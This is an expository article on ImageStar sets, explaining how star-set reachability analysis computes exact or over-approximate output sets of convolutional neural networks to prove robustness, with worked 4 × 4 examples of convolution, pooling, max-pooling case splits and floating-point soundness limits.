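# ImageStar sets for reachability of convolutional neural networks

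## Convolutional classifiers and the robustness question

An ImageStar describes infinitely many images using one fixed image, a finite list of images to add to it, and linear limits on how much of each to add. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageStars in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* to compute every output that a convolutional neural network can give when its input image varies within stated limits. A convolutional neural network is a program that assigns a label, such as "7" or "bell pepper", to an image, using numerical settings learned from example images.

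Computing every output matters because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can flip the network's label, and attackers can find such changes easily. An engineer who wants to put a classifier in a car would therefore want a proof that no change of a given kind flips the label, since a good average score on test images does not guarantee this.

### What the network computes

An image is represented as an array of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels, which is one for grey images and three for colour. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 × 28 × 1 arrays, or 784 numbers each. Each layer of the network takes in an array and outputs another. The arrays between layers usually have many more than three channels and no longer look like pictures, but they are also called images.

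A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products over all channels, and adds a constant called the bias. Each filter produces one channel of the output. Tran and colleagues use as an example a filter with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0) and bias −1. On an image patch with rows (2, 4) and (1, 3), it gives 2 + 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 4.

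Batch normalization rescales each channel. After training, its constants are fixed, and it replaces each pixel x with γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance from the training data, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Pooling layers shrink the image by reducing each small block of pixels, the pooling window, to one value. Average pooling takes the mean, which is 2.5 for the patch above, and max pooling takes the largest pixel, which is 4. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to each pixel, which replaces negative values with zero. A fully connected layer flattens the image into a vector x and computes Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector. The last fully connected layer outputs one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert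 the scores to probabilities, but this doesn't change which class ranks highest, so an analysis can use the scores directly.

Convolution, batch normalization, average pooling and fully connected layers are all *affine*, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with the same weights for every image. ReLU and max pooling are not affine, because the formula that applies depends on the input, and they cause nearly all the difficulty in what follows. In the patch above, the max-pooled value equals the top-right pixel as long as that pixel stays above 3. If it drops to 2.5, the output equals the bottom-right pixel instead.

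### The robustness question

The robustness question is whether a classifier gives the correct label t to every image in a set I of altered versions of an image. It does if the score f_t(x) is higher than f_j(x) for every x in I and every other class j. Usually, the set contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some ε. Tran and colleagues allow any set defined by linear constraints, so the set could also contain, for example, all versions of a digit in which only the bright pixels get darker.

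The robustness question is local, so a proof for one picture of a 7 and one kind of alteration does not extend to other pictures of a 7 or to other alterations, such as rotation or blur.

If the network misclassifies even one sample from I, the answer is no, but classifying any number of samples correctly leaves the rest of this very large set unchecked. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that if each of the 784 pixels of a digit could take just two values, there would be 2^784 images to try, a number with 237 digits. Real perturbation sets allow a continuum of values. Attack algorithms that follow the network's gradient are far better at finding failures than random sampling, but an unsuccessful attack does not prove that the set contains no misclassified images.

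For ReLU networks, finding the smallest input change that flips a label is NP-complete, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to motivate their approximate method. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, so a method that always returns the right answer should be expected to take impractically long on some networks.

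### Computing all outputs at once

The alternative to sampling is to push the whole set I through the network. The *reachable set* of a layer is the set of all outputs that the layer can give on a set of inputs, and one can build it up a layer at a time:

R_1 = { L_1(x) : x in I }, and R_i = { L_i(y) : y in R_(i−1) } for each later layer,

where L_i is the function that layer i computes. If the score of class t is the highest everywhere in the last reachable set, the network is *provably robust* on I. Each R_i holds infinitely many arrays, so the whole plan depends on having a finite description of such sets that a layer can transform at reasonable cost.

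A computed set is *exact* if it equals the true reachable set, and *over-approximate* if it contains the true set and possibly more. An over-approximation is enough to prove robustness, because if class t wins at every point of the larger set, it also wins at every point of the true set. If class t loses at some point of the larger set, the result is "unknown", because the computation does not show whether any image in I produces that point.

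A network with one input and two ReLUs shows this. Let x range over [−1, 1], let y1 = ReLU(x) and y2 = ReLU(−x), and let the correct class beat its only rival by the margin m = 1.5 − y1 − y2. For any x, one ReLU is zero and the other equals |x|, so m is never below 0.5 and the network is robust. Now suppose an analysis keeps only a range for each neuron. Both y1 and y2 lie in [0, 1], and these ranges allow the pair (1, 1), which would make the margin −0.5. No input produces that pair, but the analysis can't rule it out, so it has to return "unknown" for a robust network.

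A *sound* verification method never certifies a network wrongly, and a *complete* one also reaches a definite verdict whenever it has enough time. Exact analysis is both, while over-approximate analysis is only sound. When an over-approximate proof fails, either the property is false or the approximation was too coarse to prove it, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues noted in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018).

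*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a verifier, written in Matlab, whose exact mode returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a set of counterexamples. When its over-approximate mode cannot return "safe", the verifier runs the network on sampled inputs, which takes little compute. It then reports "unsafe" if one of those inputs violates the property, and "unknown" otherwise.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, describes the exact mode as often infeasible for very large networks, so over-approximation is still needed. NNV's ordinary over-approximate mode produces sets that contain the exact ones. Its "relaxed" mode, which has adjustable looseness, produces sets that contain those of the ordinary over-approximate mode.

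### Linear programs

How loose an over-approximation is depends largely on whether it tracks the relations between neurons. The standard tool for using these relations is the *linear program* (LP), which maximises or minimises a linear expression in several variables, subject to linear inequalities on them. An LP solver returns the true optimum or reports that no values satisfy the inequalities. Verifiers use the optimum to find the range of a pixel or the smallest margin, and they use a report of no solution to show that a set is empty.

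A ReLU is not linear, but linear inequalities can fence it in. If the input x of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities enclose a triangle in the (x, y) plane, and the graph of the ReLU forms two of its sides. In the small network above, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so y1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. An LP that maximises y1 + y2 returns 1 because x cancels, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds. The set is still an over-approximation, since it allows y1 = y2 = 0.5 at x = 0, where both are actually zero. But both upper bounds depend on the same x, a link that is missing when each neuron has a separate range.

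The analysis can be slow because it may need to solve an LP for each bound on each neuron. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stress in *Beta-CROWN* that LP solvers are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors, which speed up most other neural network computations. Many of the methods that compete with star sets are designed to avoid LPs.

### Three other approaches

DeepZ, the verifier that Singh and colleagues presented in 2018, uses *zonotopes*. It writes each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms that vary between −1 and 1. Neurons share noise terms, so this form captures how their values vary together. DeepZ computes the effect of affine layers exactly, and a neuron's range is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, DeepZ encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram and adds a new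 noise term. The method is still in use. The experiments in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) use DeepZ and plain intervals because DeepPoly was too slow at their scale.

DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) gives each neuron a numerical range and two linear bounds, one lower and one upper, in terms of earlier neurons. For a ReLU, it keeps the triangle's upper side and whichever lower side gives the smaller area, because keeping both lower sides could make the number of constraints grow rapidly. CROWN, from Zhang and colleagues, also bounds each activation between two lines, and it handles smooth functions such as tanh as well as ReLU. It then substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until each output is bounded by a linear function of the input image. It doesn't need an LP because the minimum of a linear function over a box of images has a closed formula.

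For a ReLU input between l = −3 and u = 1, the triangle has area 1.5, DeepPoly's region has area 2 and DeepZ's parallelogram has area 3. The triangle lies inside both of the others, so it is never looser for the same l and u. This does not settle which method gives the better final bound, because l and u come from an earlier approximation. Wang and colleagues argue that a method that takes little compute but keeps improving those intermediate ranges can end up tighter than an LP that takes them as given.

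Branch and bound makes any of these incomplete methods complete. It picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign, splits the problem into a case where that input is at least zero and a case where it is negative, and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. A case with a positive bound is finished, and the method splits any other case on another ReLU. The small network needs only one split, even with plain ranges. If x ≥ 0, then y2 = 0 and y1 ≤ 1, so the margin is at least 0.5, and the case x < 0 is symmetric. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU.

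The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds. CROWN alone cannot use a condition such as "this neuron's input is at least zero", so Wang and colleagues added such conditions to the bound through multipliers, the β in the name. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, and a few steps of gradient ascent find a good value of β. The α is the slope of the lower line at each undecided ReLU, which the tool also tunes by gradient ascent.

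### Where star sets come from

The idea behind ImageStars is older than its use on neural networks. In *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) showed that n + 1 simulations are enough to check the safety of an n-dimensional linear dynamical system, meaning one whose next state is a linear function of its present state. One simulation begins at a chosen starting point, and each of the other n begins at that point shifted by one unit along a different axis. Any other start is a weighted combination of these starts, so by superposition its trajectory is the same weighted combination of the simulated trajectories.

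In 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the corresponding kind of set, the *star set*, to fully connected ReLU networks. A star set consists of all vectors c + α1 v1 + ... + αm vm whose weights α satisfy a list of linear constraints, C α ≤ d. Two operations on it take little computation. Applying an affine layer Wx + b replaces c with Wc + b and each v with Wv, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Restricting the set to points that satisfy a linear inequality adds one row to C and d. For example, the square of points with both coordinates between −1 and 1 is a star with centre (0, 0), the two unit vectors, and four constraints on α1 and α2. Its right half, where the first coordinate is at least zero, is the same star with a fifth constraint, −α1 ≤ 0.

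The first of these operations takes a lot of computation when a polyhedron is described in the usual way, by its faces or corners, and this had held back earlier exact methods. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) cites the same two operations as its reason for using stars. A zonotope is the special case of a star in which each weight ranges over its own interval. The more general constraints let a star record the outcome of a split or the full triangle around a ReLU, but they also mean that finding a pixel's exact range requires solving an LP.

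Hoang-Dung Tran, Weiming Xiang and Taylor Johnson co-wrote both the 2019 paper and, with Stanley Bak, the 2020 paper on ImageStars. The 2020 paper replaces the vectors c and v with whole multi-channel images, so that convolutional and pooling layers can operate on them directly.

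## The ImageStar form and the layers that act on it exactly

An ImageStar has three parts: an anchor image, a list of generator images and a predicate. The anchor image c is an array with height h, width w and nc channels, and the generator images v1, ..., vm are arrays of the same size. The predicate is a list of linear constraints, C α ≤ d, on m numbers α1, ..., αm, the predicate variables. Together they describe the set

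{ c + α1 v1 + ... + αm vm : C α ≤ d }.

With p constraints, C has p rows and m columns, and d has p entries. The set is empty exactly when no α satisfies all the constraints.

Tran and colleagues illustrate the definition with a 4 × 4 grey image in which one pixel varies:

```
anchor c          generator v
0  4  1  2        0  1  0  0
2  3  2  3        0  0  0  0
1  3  1  2        0  0  0  0
2  1  3  2        0  0  0  0
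```

The single predicate variable α lies between −2 and 2. Pixel (1, 2), in row 1 and column 2, equals 4 + α, so it can take any value from 2 to 6, while the other fifteen pixels stay fixed. The limits on α can be written as α ≤ 2 and −α ≤ 2, so C is the column (1, −1) and d is (2, 2).

The same set has many descriptions. A generator with 2 at pixel (1, 2) and a variable between −1 and 1 gives the same images. An anchor with 0 at that pixel and a variable between 2 and 6 also gives these images, although that anchor lies outside the set.

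### Three attacks written as ImageStars

The 4 × 4 example is a small case of the most common attack, a bounded change to chosen pixels. Each pixel the attacker may change gets its own generator, with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere, and its own variable αi, with −ε ≤ αi ≤ ε. If the attacker may change every pixel of an MNIST digit, the set has 784 generators. For a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels, a common input size for photo classifiers, it has 150,528, and even storing them becomes a problem. Further rows of C can constrain several pixels together. For example, the row α1 + ... + αm ≤ 5 caps the net brightness the attacker can add.

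The *brightening attack* changes only the bright pixels. Tran and colleagues use it on MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. Despite the name, their version darkens the image. Every pixel xi at or above a threshold can take any value between 0 and δxi, where δ is a small fraction. With δ = 0.01, for example, a pixel of value 255 can take any value from 0 to 2.55. In the ImageStar for this attack, the anchor is the original image with the attacked pixels set to 0. Each attacked pixel has its own generator, which is δxi at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the constraints are 0 ≤ αi ≤ 1. On the 4 × 4 image, a threshold of 4 and δ = 0.05 affect only pixel (1, 2), which becomes 0.2α.

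The original image is not in this set, because δ is below 1 and every attacked pixel must lose most of its brightness. A proof on this set therefore shows that the network still recognises a digit whose brightest pixels are nearly black, but it does not cover the original digit with slightly dimmer pixels.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same paper uses a brightening attack that does raise pixel values. Pixels run from 0 to 1, and any pixel at or above 1 − δ can rise to any value up to 1. The anchor is now the original image, so the set contains that image at α = 0. The generator for pixel i holds 1 − xi, and αi again runs from 0 to 1. Because δ measures different things in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, its values can't be compared between them.

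The last kind of attack starts from an image that already fools the network. DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a small change that flips the label, turns an original image into an adversarial one. Let diff be the adversarial image minus the original, pixel by pixel. Tran and colleagues consider the images

original + (l + α) · diff, with 0 ≤ α ≤ δmax,

where l is the fraction of the attack already applied and δmax is a very small number. This is an ImageStar whose anchor is original + l · diff and whose only generator is diff. Suppose an attack on the 4 × 4 image raises pixel (1, 2) from 4 to 6 and lowers pixel (3, 3) from 1 to 0. With l = 0.5, those pixels become 5 + 2α and 0.5 − α, and one variable moves both. An attack that alters all 150,528 values of a large photograph also needs just one generator. In exchange, the set is a short line segment, and a proof covers only the images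 on that segment.

In all three encodings each constraint limits a single variable, so a zonotope could describe the same sets. The more general predicate becomes useful deeper in the network, where ReLU and max pooling add constraints that link several variables. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot be a triangle, the shape that bounds a ReLU.

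### Why affine layers are exact

One argument covers convolution, average pooling, fully connected layers and batch normalization. An affine layer computes Ax + b, where A holds the weights that it applies to the input pixels and b holds the constants. For an image x = c + α1 v1 + ... + αm vm, the output is

A(c + α1 v1 + ... + αm vm) + b = (Ac + b) + α1 (Av1) + ... + αm (Avm).

The layer maps the anchor c to Ac + b and the generators v1, ..., vm to Av1, ..., Avm, adding the constant b only to the anchor. The new ImageStar has this anchor and these generators, with the same weights α and the same predicate.

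This new set contains every output of the layer, because the α that gave the input image satisfies the predicate. It contains nothing else, because any member comes from an α that satisfies the predicate, and the layer produces that member from the image in the input set given by the same α. The new set therefore equals the true reachable set. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* proves the corresponding property for star sets of vectors.

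The computation needs no LP, only m + 1 passes through the layer for an ImageStar with m generators. For convolution and average pooling, NNV makes these passes with functions from MatConvNet, a Matlab library for running ordinary networks. Since the output is again an ImageStar, the computation is exact through any unbroken run of affine layers.

An affine layer also keeps the number of generators, even when one becomes zero everywhere. For example, if a filter multiplies the only varying pixel by 0, the output no longer depends on α, but α stays in the predicate.

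### The four layers on the example

**Convolution.** Suppose the filter has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), a bias of −1 and a stride of 2, so that it covers four separate 2 × 2 windows. In the top-left window of the anchor it gives 0 + 4 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The other three windows give 0, 1 and −1, so the new anchor has rows (1, 0) and (1, −1). Without the bias, the filter gives 1 in the top-left window of the generator and 0 in the others. The output set therefore consists of the images with rows (1 + α, 0) and (1, −1), with α still between −2 and 2. When α = 2, for example, the varying pixel is 6 and the filter gives 0 + 6 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 3, which equals 1 + α.

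The example also shows why the bias must not be added to the generators. If it were, the convolved generator would have rows (0, −1) and (−1, −1). The first output pixel would then be constant even though the disturbance reaches it, and the other three would vary even though the disturbance does not reach them.

Real convolutional layers have three more settings. Padding surrounds the image with a border of zeros, stride sets how far the filter moves at each step, and dilation spreads the filter's weights apart. These settings only determine which pixels each weight multiplies, so the layer remains affine. The generators grow with the number of filters, so a layer with 64 filters that keeps the height and width of a three-channel image gives every generator about 21 times as many entries.

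**Average pooling.** This layer adds no constant, so it applies the same averaging to the anchor and the generators. With 2 × 2 windows, the first output pixel is (0 + 4 + α + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.25 + 0.25α, and the others are 2, 1.75 and 2. The disturbance is now a quarter of its original size, and the first pixel ranges from 1.75 to 2.75.

Max pooling on the same window returns 4 + α when α is at least −1 and 3 otherwise, so no single anchor and generator can represent its output with the original predicate. ReLU has the same problem after the convolution, because 1 + α is negative when α is below −1.

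**Fully connected layers.** The layer flattens the anchor and each generator, multiplies each of them by W and adds the bias vector to the anchor alone. Suppose that a network passes the convolved image straight to a fully connected layer with two classes, A and B. Read row by row, the flattened image is (1 + α, 0, 1, −1). Let class A have weights (1, 0, 2, 0) and bias 1, and let class B have weights (0.5, 1, 0, −1) and bias 0.5. The scores are then

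f_A = 4 + α and f_B = 2 + 0.5α.

These scores are again a star, with centre (4, 2), one generator (1, 0.5) and the constraints that α had at the input.

**Batch normalization.** Write s for γ/√(σ² + ε), the factor by which the layer scales a channel. The layer replaces each pixel x with s(x − μ) + β, so the new parts of the ImageStar are

c' = s c + β − s μ, and v'i = s vi for each generator.

Let γ = 3, σ² + ε = 4, μ = 2 and β = 1. Then s = 1.5 and the shift β − sμ is −2, so the pixel 4 + α becomes 1.5(4 + α) − 2 = 4 + 1.5α. Its range widens from [2, 6] to [1, 7]. In an image with several channels, each channel has its own s, μ and β, and the same argument applies to each.

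This result requires μ and σ² to be fixed, as they are after training. During training, the layer usually computes them from the current batch of images. It would then divide the pixel by a standard deviation that depends on α, and the output would not be linear in α. The proof therefore applies to a trained network in prediction mode, which is the mode a deployed classifier uses.

The proofs do not depend on how a program stores the images. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the SparseImageStar, which flattens the images into columns and keeps only the nonzero entries. Flattening removes the information about which pixels are neighbours, so StarV shifts the stored indices to recover the layout, then convolves and averages the sparse columns directly. The saving is large because a generator for one pixel is zero almost everywhere. After a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1,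 it has at most nine nonzero entries per channel. The other entries stay zero because the bias is not added to generators.

### The range of a pixel

Affine layers can be applied to an ImageStar without computing the values its pixels can take, but applying ReLU requires checking whether a pixel can be negative, and max pooling requires finding which pixels can be the largest in their window. The pixel at position q equals c(q) + α1 v1(q) + ... + αm vm(q), which is linear in α, so two LPs over the predicate, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, give its exact range.

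Solving two linear programs (LPs) for every pixel takes too long on large networks. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the ranges of all pixels in a set of 224 × 224 × 32 images would take about 10 hours if each LP took 0.01 seconds. Such an image has 1,605,632 pixels, so solving two LPs per pixel would take 8.9 hours for one layer and one input set, which is close to their estimate.

The quick alternative bounds each pixel using the range of each predicate variable separately. If αi lies between li and ui, the term αi vi(q) lies between the smaller and the larger of li vi(q) and ui vi(q). Adding c(q) to the sum of the smaller values gives a lower bound on the pixel, and adding it to the sum of the larger values gives an upper bound. This takes a few multiplications and additions per pixel. The bounds are exact if every constraint limits only one variable. This is true of the three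 attacks above, so their quick ranges stay exact until the first ReLU or max pooling layer that has to add constraints linking several variables.

Once constraints link the variables, the quick range can be much wider than the true one. Suppose that pixel (2, 1) of the 4 × 4 image also varies, as 2 + α2, while pixel (1, 2) is 4 + α1. Both variables lie between −2 and 2, and the attack is smooth, so α1 and α2 differ by at most 0.5. The filter multiplies pixel (2, 1) by −1, so the first pixel after the convolution is 1 + α1 − α2. The quick range is [−3, 5] because it ignores the constraint between the variables and allows, for example, α1 = −2 with α2 = 2. The LPs include the constraint and return [0.5, 1.5]. The pixel is therefore positive for every image in the set, and a ReLU would leave it unchanged, but the quick range alone leaves its sign undecided.

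The quick range always contains the true one, so a pixel whose quick range is entirely positive is positive for every image in the set. Similarly, a pixel cannot be the largest in its window if its quick upper bound lies below another pixel's lower bound. Tran and colleagues first use the quick ranges to discard most of the pixels, then solve LPs only for the rest.

Later versions of NNV narrow the quick ranges with a zonotope. In *NNV 2.0*, Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues describe a filter in which each star carries an outer zonotope, which contains the star. As in DeepZ, computing a pixel's range over the zonotope takes only a sum, and the shared noise terms can make this range narrower than the one from separate variables.

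For example, let α lie between −1 and 1, let y = ReLU(α), and let the next layer compute z = y − α + 0.6. The true range of z is [0.6, 1.6]. An over-approximate star represents y by a new variable between 0 and 1, with constraints that tie it to α. The three ways of bounding z give different results.

| Method | Range of z | Does it show that z is always positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variable ranges | [−0.4, 2.6] | No |
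| Outer zonotope, with the ReLU enclosed as in DeepZ | [0.1, 1.6] | Yes |
| Two LPs over the star | [0.6, 1.6] | Yes |

The zonotope writes y as 0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25η, where η is a noise term between −1 and 1. Subtracting α leaves an α term of −0.5α, so part of the variation cancels, as it does in the true network. The filter therefore determines the sign of z without an LP.

NNV's relaxed mode lets the user skip a chosen share of the remaining LPs and use estimates instead, which can lose much precision. *NNV 2.0* reports results for one property on 45 ACAS Xu networks, which are small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The exact method proved that 42 of them satisfy the property, and the ordinary over-approximate method proved it for 29. Skipping a quarter of the LPs reduced this to 8, and skipping them all reduced it to none.

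The time per network hardly changed at first, from 0.64 to 0.62 seconds, and fell to 0.03 seconds only when the tool solved no LPs. These networks have 300 ReLUs and five inputs, so the figures aren't enough to predict the loss on an image classifier. They show that poor ranges at the ReLUs can make the final bound useless even when the set is exact through every affine layer.

### Reading robustness off the output set

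After the last fully connected layer, the reachable set is a star of score vectors. To show that class t always has the highest score, one minimises f_t − f_j over the predicate for every other class j. Each minimum takes one LP, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 999 LPs per output set. If all the minima are positive, the network is provably robust on the input set. If the analysis has split the set, the minima must be positive for every output set.

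For the two classes above, f_A − f_B = 2 + 0.5α, which has a minimum of 1 at α = −2, so the toy network is robust. Comparing the scores' separate ranges would not have shown this, because the range of f_A, [2, 6], overlaps that of f_B, [1, 3]. Separate ranges are enough when the lowest score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of every other class. Tran and colleagues use plots of such ranges to illustrate their results.

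Bak and colleagues pose the same problem as checking whether the output set intersects an unsafe set defined by linear constraints. For a star with centre c and generator matrix G, the constraint a · y ≤ e on an output y becomes (aG)α ≤ e − a · c on the predicate variables. In the toy network, the unsafe outputs satisfy f_A − f_B ≤ 0, so a = (1, −1) and e = 0, which gives 0.5α ≤ −2, or α ≤ −4. No α between −2 and 2 satisfies this, so the intersection is empty and the network is robust.

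When the intersection is not empty, the variables also help to locate the images that cause the failure. If the bias of class A is −0.5 instead of 1, then f_A = 2.5 + α. The same calculation now gives α ≤ −1, so the intersection contains every α from −2 to −1. Because affine layers don't change the meaning of α, substituting these values into the input ImageStar gives the images in which pixel (1, 2) lies between 2 and 3. The scores tie when the pixel is 3. When it is 2, the scores are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the network picks the wrong class.

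An exact analysis can return a whole set of counterexamples because its case splits only add constraints on the original variables. Every α that remains in an unsafe output set therefore gives a real input image that the network maps to an unsafe output. An over-approximate analysis adds new variables for undecided pixels, and the solver can assign them values that the network would not produce. The original variables then give only a possible counterexample, which still has to be tested on the network.

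### Residual additions

Many modern image classifiers contain *residual connections*, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, y = x + F(x). The proofs above do not cover them, because Tran and colleagues define a network as a chain in which each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input. The ImageStar form can handle the addition exactly, but only if the tool tracks which variables x and F(x) share.

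Suppose the block multiplies the varying pixel 4 + α by −0.5, giving −2 − 0.5α. Adding the two anchors, and adding the generators that belong to the same variable, gives the sum 2 + 0.5α, with range [1, 3]. The *Minkowski sum* of the two sets ignores their shared dependence on α and adds every value in [2, 6] to every value in [−3, −1], giving [−1, 5]. This is sound because it contains the true result, but a ReLU after the addition would appear undecided even though its input is always positive.

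If F contains ReLUs, the block's output can have additional variables and constraints. Giving the skipped image zero generators for the new variables gives both images the same variables, and the sum uses the predicate of the block's output, which includes the original constraints. In an exact analysis, if the set has been split, the program must also add each piece to the skipped image restricted to that piece's constraints. The addition itself then introduces no error.

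The same difficulty arises when a neural network controls a machine, because the next state depends on the current state both directly and through the controller. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) handles this case with zonotopes whose noise terms must also satisfy linear equations. Its exact formula keeps the dependence between the direct term and the controller term. According to the paper, taking the Minkowski sum of the two terms would give an over-approximation. In the paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues likewise attribute the precision of star sets in such control loops to the shared predicate variables.

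It is less clear how the ImageStar tools handle residual networks in practice, because the tables of supported layers in *NNV 2.0* and *StarV* list convolution, pooling, normalization and fully connected layers but no addition layer. An "unknown" result on a residual network could come from either a Minkowski sum or the ReLUs, so it helps to check which kind of addition the tool performed.

### Exact in real arithmetic

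The computed set equals the true reachable set in real arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so both the verifier and the network make rounding errors. The verifier rounds when it convolves the anchor and the generators. The LP solvers that NNV and StarV offer, including linprog, GLPK and Gurobi, also use floating point and accept answers within a small tolerance. A minimum margin that a solver reports as 10⁻⁹ is therefore weak evidence that the true margin is positive.

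The deployed network also rounds, so its result can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts the two large numbers first. A graphics processor and an ordinary processor may add up the products of one filter in different orders, so the same trained network can give slightly different scores on different machines.

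*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to produce adversarial images that contradict a verifier's claim. An attacker who can alter the network's architecture or weights could also make CROWN give wrong results. The paper concludes that a verifier gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively.

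In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve the whole problem. They distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which means bounding the network's full-precision output, from *practical soundness*, which means bounding the deployed network's floating-point output. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently as a result. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

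Both attacks require an adversary who looks for rounding errors, and the 2025 attack also needs a network built for the purpose. They do not show that rounding would change the label an ordinary trained classifier assigns, and a margin far larger than the rounding error gives some protection in that case. An analysis described as "exact" gives no such protection against a supplier who might have tampered with the network. Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute. The 2020 paper suggests quantized networks as one way to avoid the rounding problem.

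Rounding also matters when the input set is extremely small. In tests on large photographs, Tran and colleagues use segments towards an adversarial image with δmax as low as 10⁻⁷. If the attack changes a pixel by 5 grey levels, the whole segment changes that pixel by 0.0000005. Single-precision numbers near 100 are about 0.0000076 apart, roughly fifteen times that change. A network that takes single-precision images on the scale from 0 to 255 would therefore receive at most two different values of that pixel across the segment. The set contains infinitely many images in real arithmetic, but only a few of them could reach such a network.

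## Max pooling and the exact case split

The argument that makes affine layers exact fails for max pooling, because which pixel is the largest in its window can depend on α.

In the 4 × 4 example from Tran and colleagues, where only pixel (1, 2) varies, max pooling with 2 × 2 windows and a stride of 2 gives one output pixel for each of four windows:

| Window | Pixels | Largest pixel |
|---|---|---|
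| Top left | 0, 4 + α, 2, 3 | 4 + α if α ≥ −1, otherwise 3 |
| Top right | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 3 |

A *max-point candidate* is a pixel that is the largest in its window for at least one image in the set. The top-left window has two candidates, 4 + α and 3. The pixel with value 2 is not a candidate, because the 3 below the varying pixel is larger in every image. A window with more than one candidate is *undecided*, so this set has one undecided window and three decided ones.

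The exact method replaces the set with one set per candidate and adds the constraint under which that candidate wins. This is a *case split*. Here it gives two ImageStars:

```
              Set 1                    Set 2
anchor        4  3                     3  3
              3  3                     3  3

generator     1  0                     0  0
              0  0                     0  0

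constraints   α ≤ 2                    α ≤ 2
              −α ≤ 2                   −α ≤ 2
              −α ≤ 1                   α ≤ −1
```

In set 1, α runs from −1 to 2 and the first output pixel runs from 3 to 6. In set 2, α runs from −2 to −1 and every input image gives the same output, with every pixel equal to 3. Both sets include α = −1, but this overlap is harmless because 4 + α equals 3 there, so the two sets agree.

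### Why one ImageStar is not enough

In this example, a single ImageStar could describe the same outputs. Its first pixel would be a new variable β between 3 and 6, and its other pixels would be 3. This works only because no other output pixel depends on α.

A disturbance usually affects several windows. Suppose the generator also has −1 at pixel (3, 2), so the attack brightens one pixel and darkens another. The bottom-left window now holds 1, 3 − α, 2 and 1. Its largest value is 3 − α when α ≤ 1 and 2 when α > 1.

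The top-left and bottom-left output pixels are 3 and 5 at α = −2, and 4 and 3 at α = 0. An ImageStar's constraints are linear, so any ImageStar that contains both of these images also contains the image halfway between them, where the two pixels are 3.5 and 4. But the network cannot produce that image, because the bottom-left pixel equals 4 only when α = −1, and the top-left pixel is then 3. No single ImageStar therefore equals the true reachable set, and an analysis has to either use several ImageStars or include some images that the network cannot produce.

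### The published algorithm

The appendix to the extended version of Tran and colleagues' paper lists the exact algorithm for a max pooling layer. The algorithm stores the anchor and the generators in one array, with the anchor first, so it can copy a pixel's anchor value and its value in every generator in one step.

If the layer uses padding, the algorithm first pads the anchor and the generators with zeros. Each padded pixel is then a constant 0, which is included in the maximum over its window. Some software ignores padded pixels when it takes the maximum, which gives a different result if all the real pixels in a border window are negative. After a ReLU layer no pixel is negative, so the two conventions agree.

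Next, the algorithm looks for the pixels in each window that could be the maximum, first using pixel ranges, which are quick to compute, and then LPs. In the top-left window, 4 + α lies in [2, 6] and another pixel is fixed at 3, so the pixels with values 0 and 2 can be ruled out without any LP.

The LPs have to compare pixels with each other because exact ranges alone don't determine which pixels can be the maximum. Suppose a window holds 4 + α and 3 + α. Their ranges, [2, 6] and [1, 5], overlap, but the first pixel is larger by 1 in every image. One LP per remaining pixel is enough. It checks whether some α satisfies the predicate and makes that pixel at least as large as each of the others. For 3 + α, the inequality 3 + α ≥ 4 + α has no solution, so that pixel is not a candidate.

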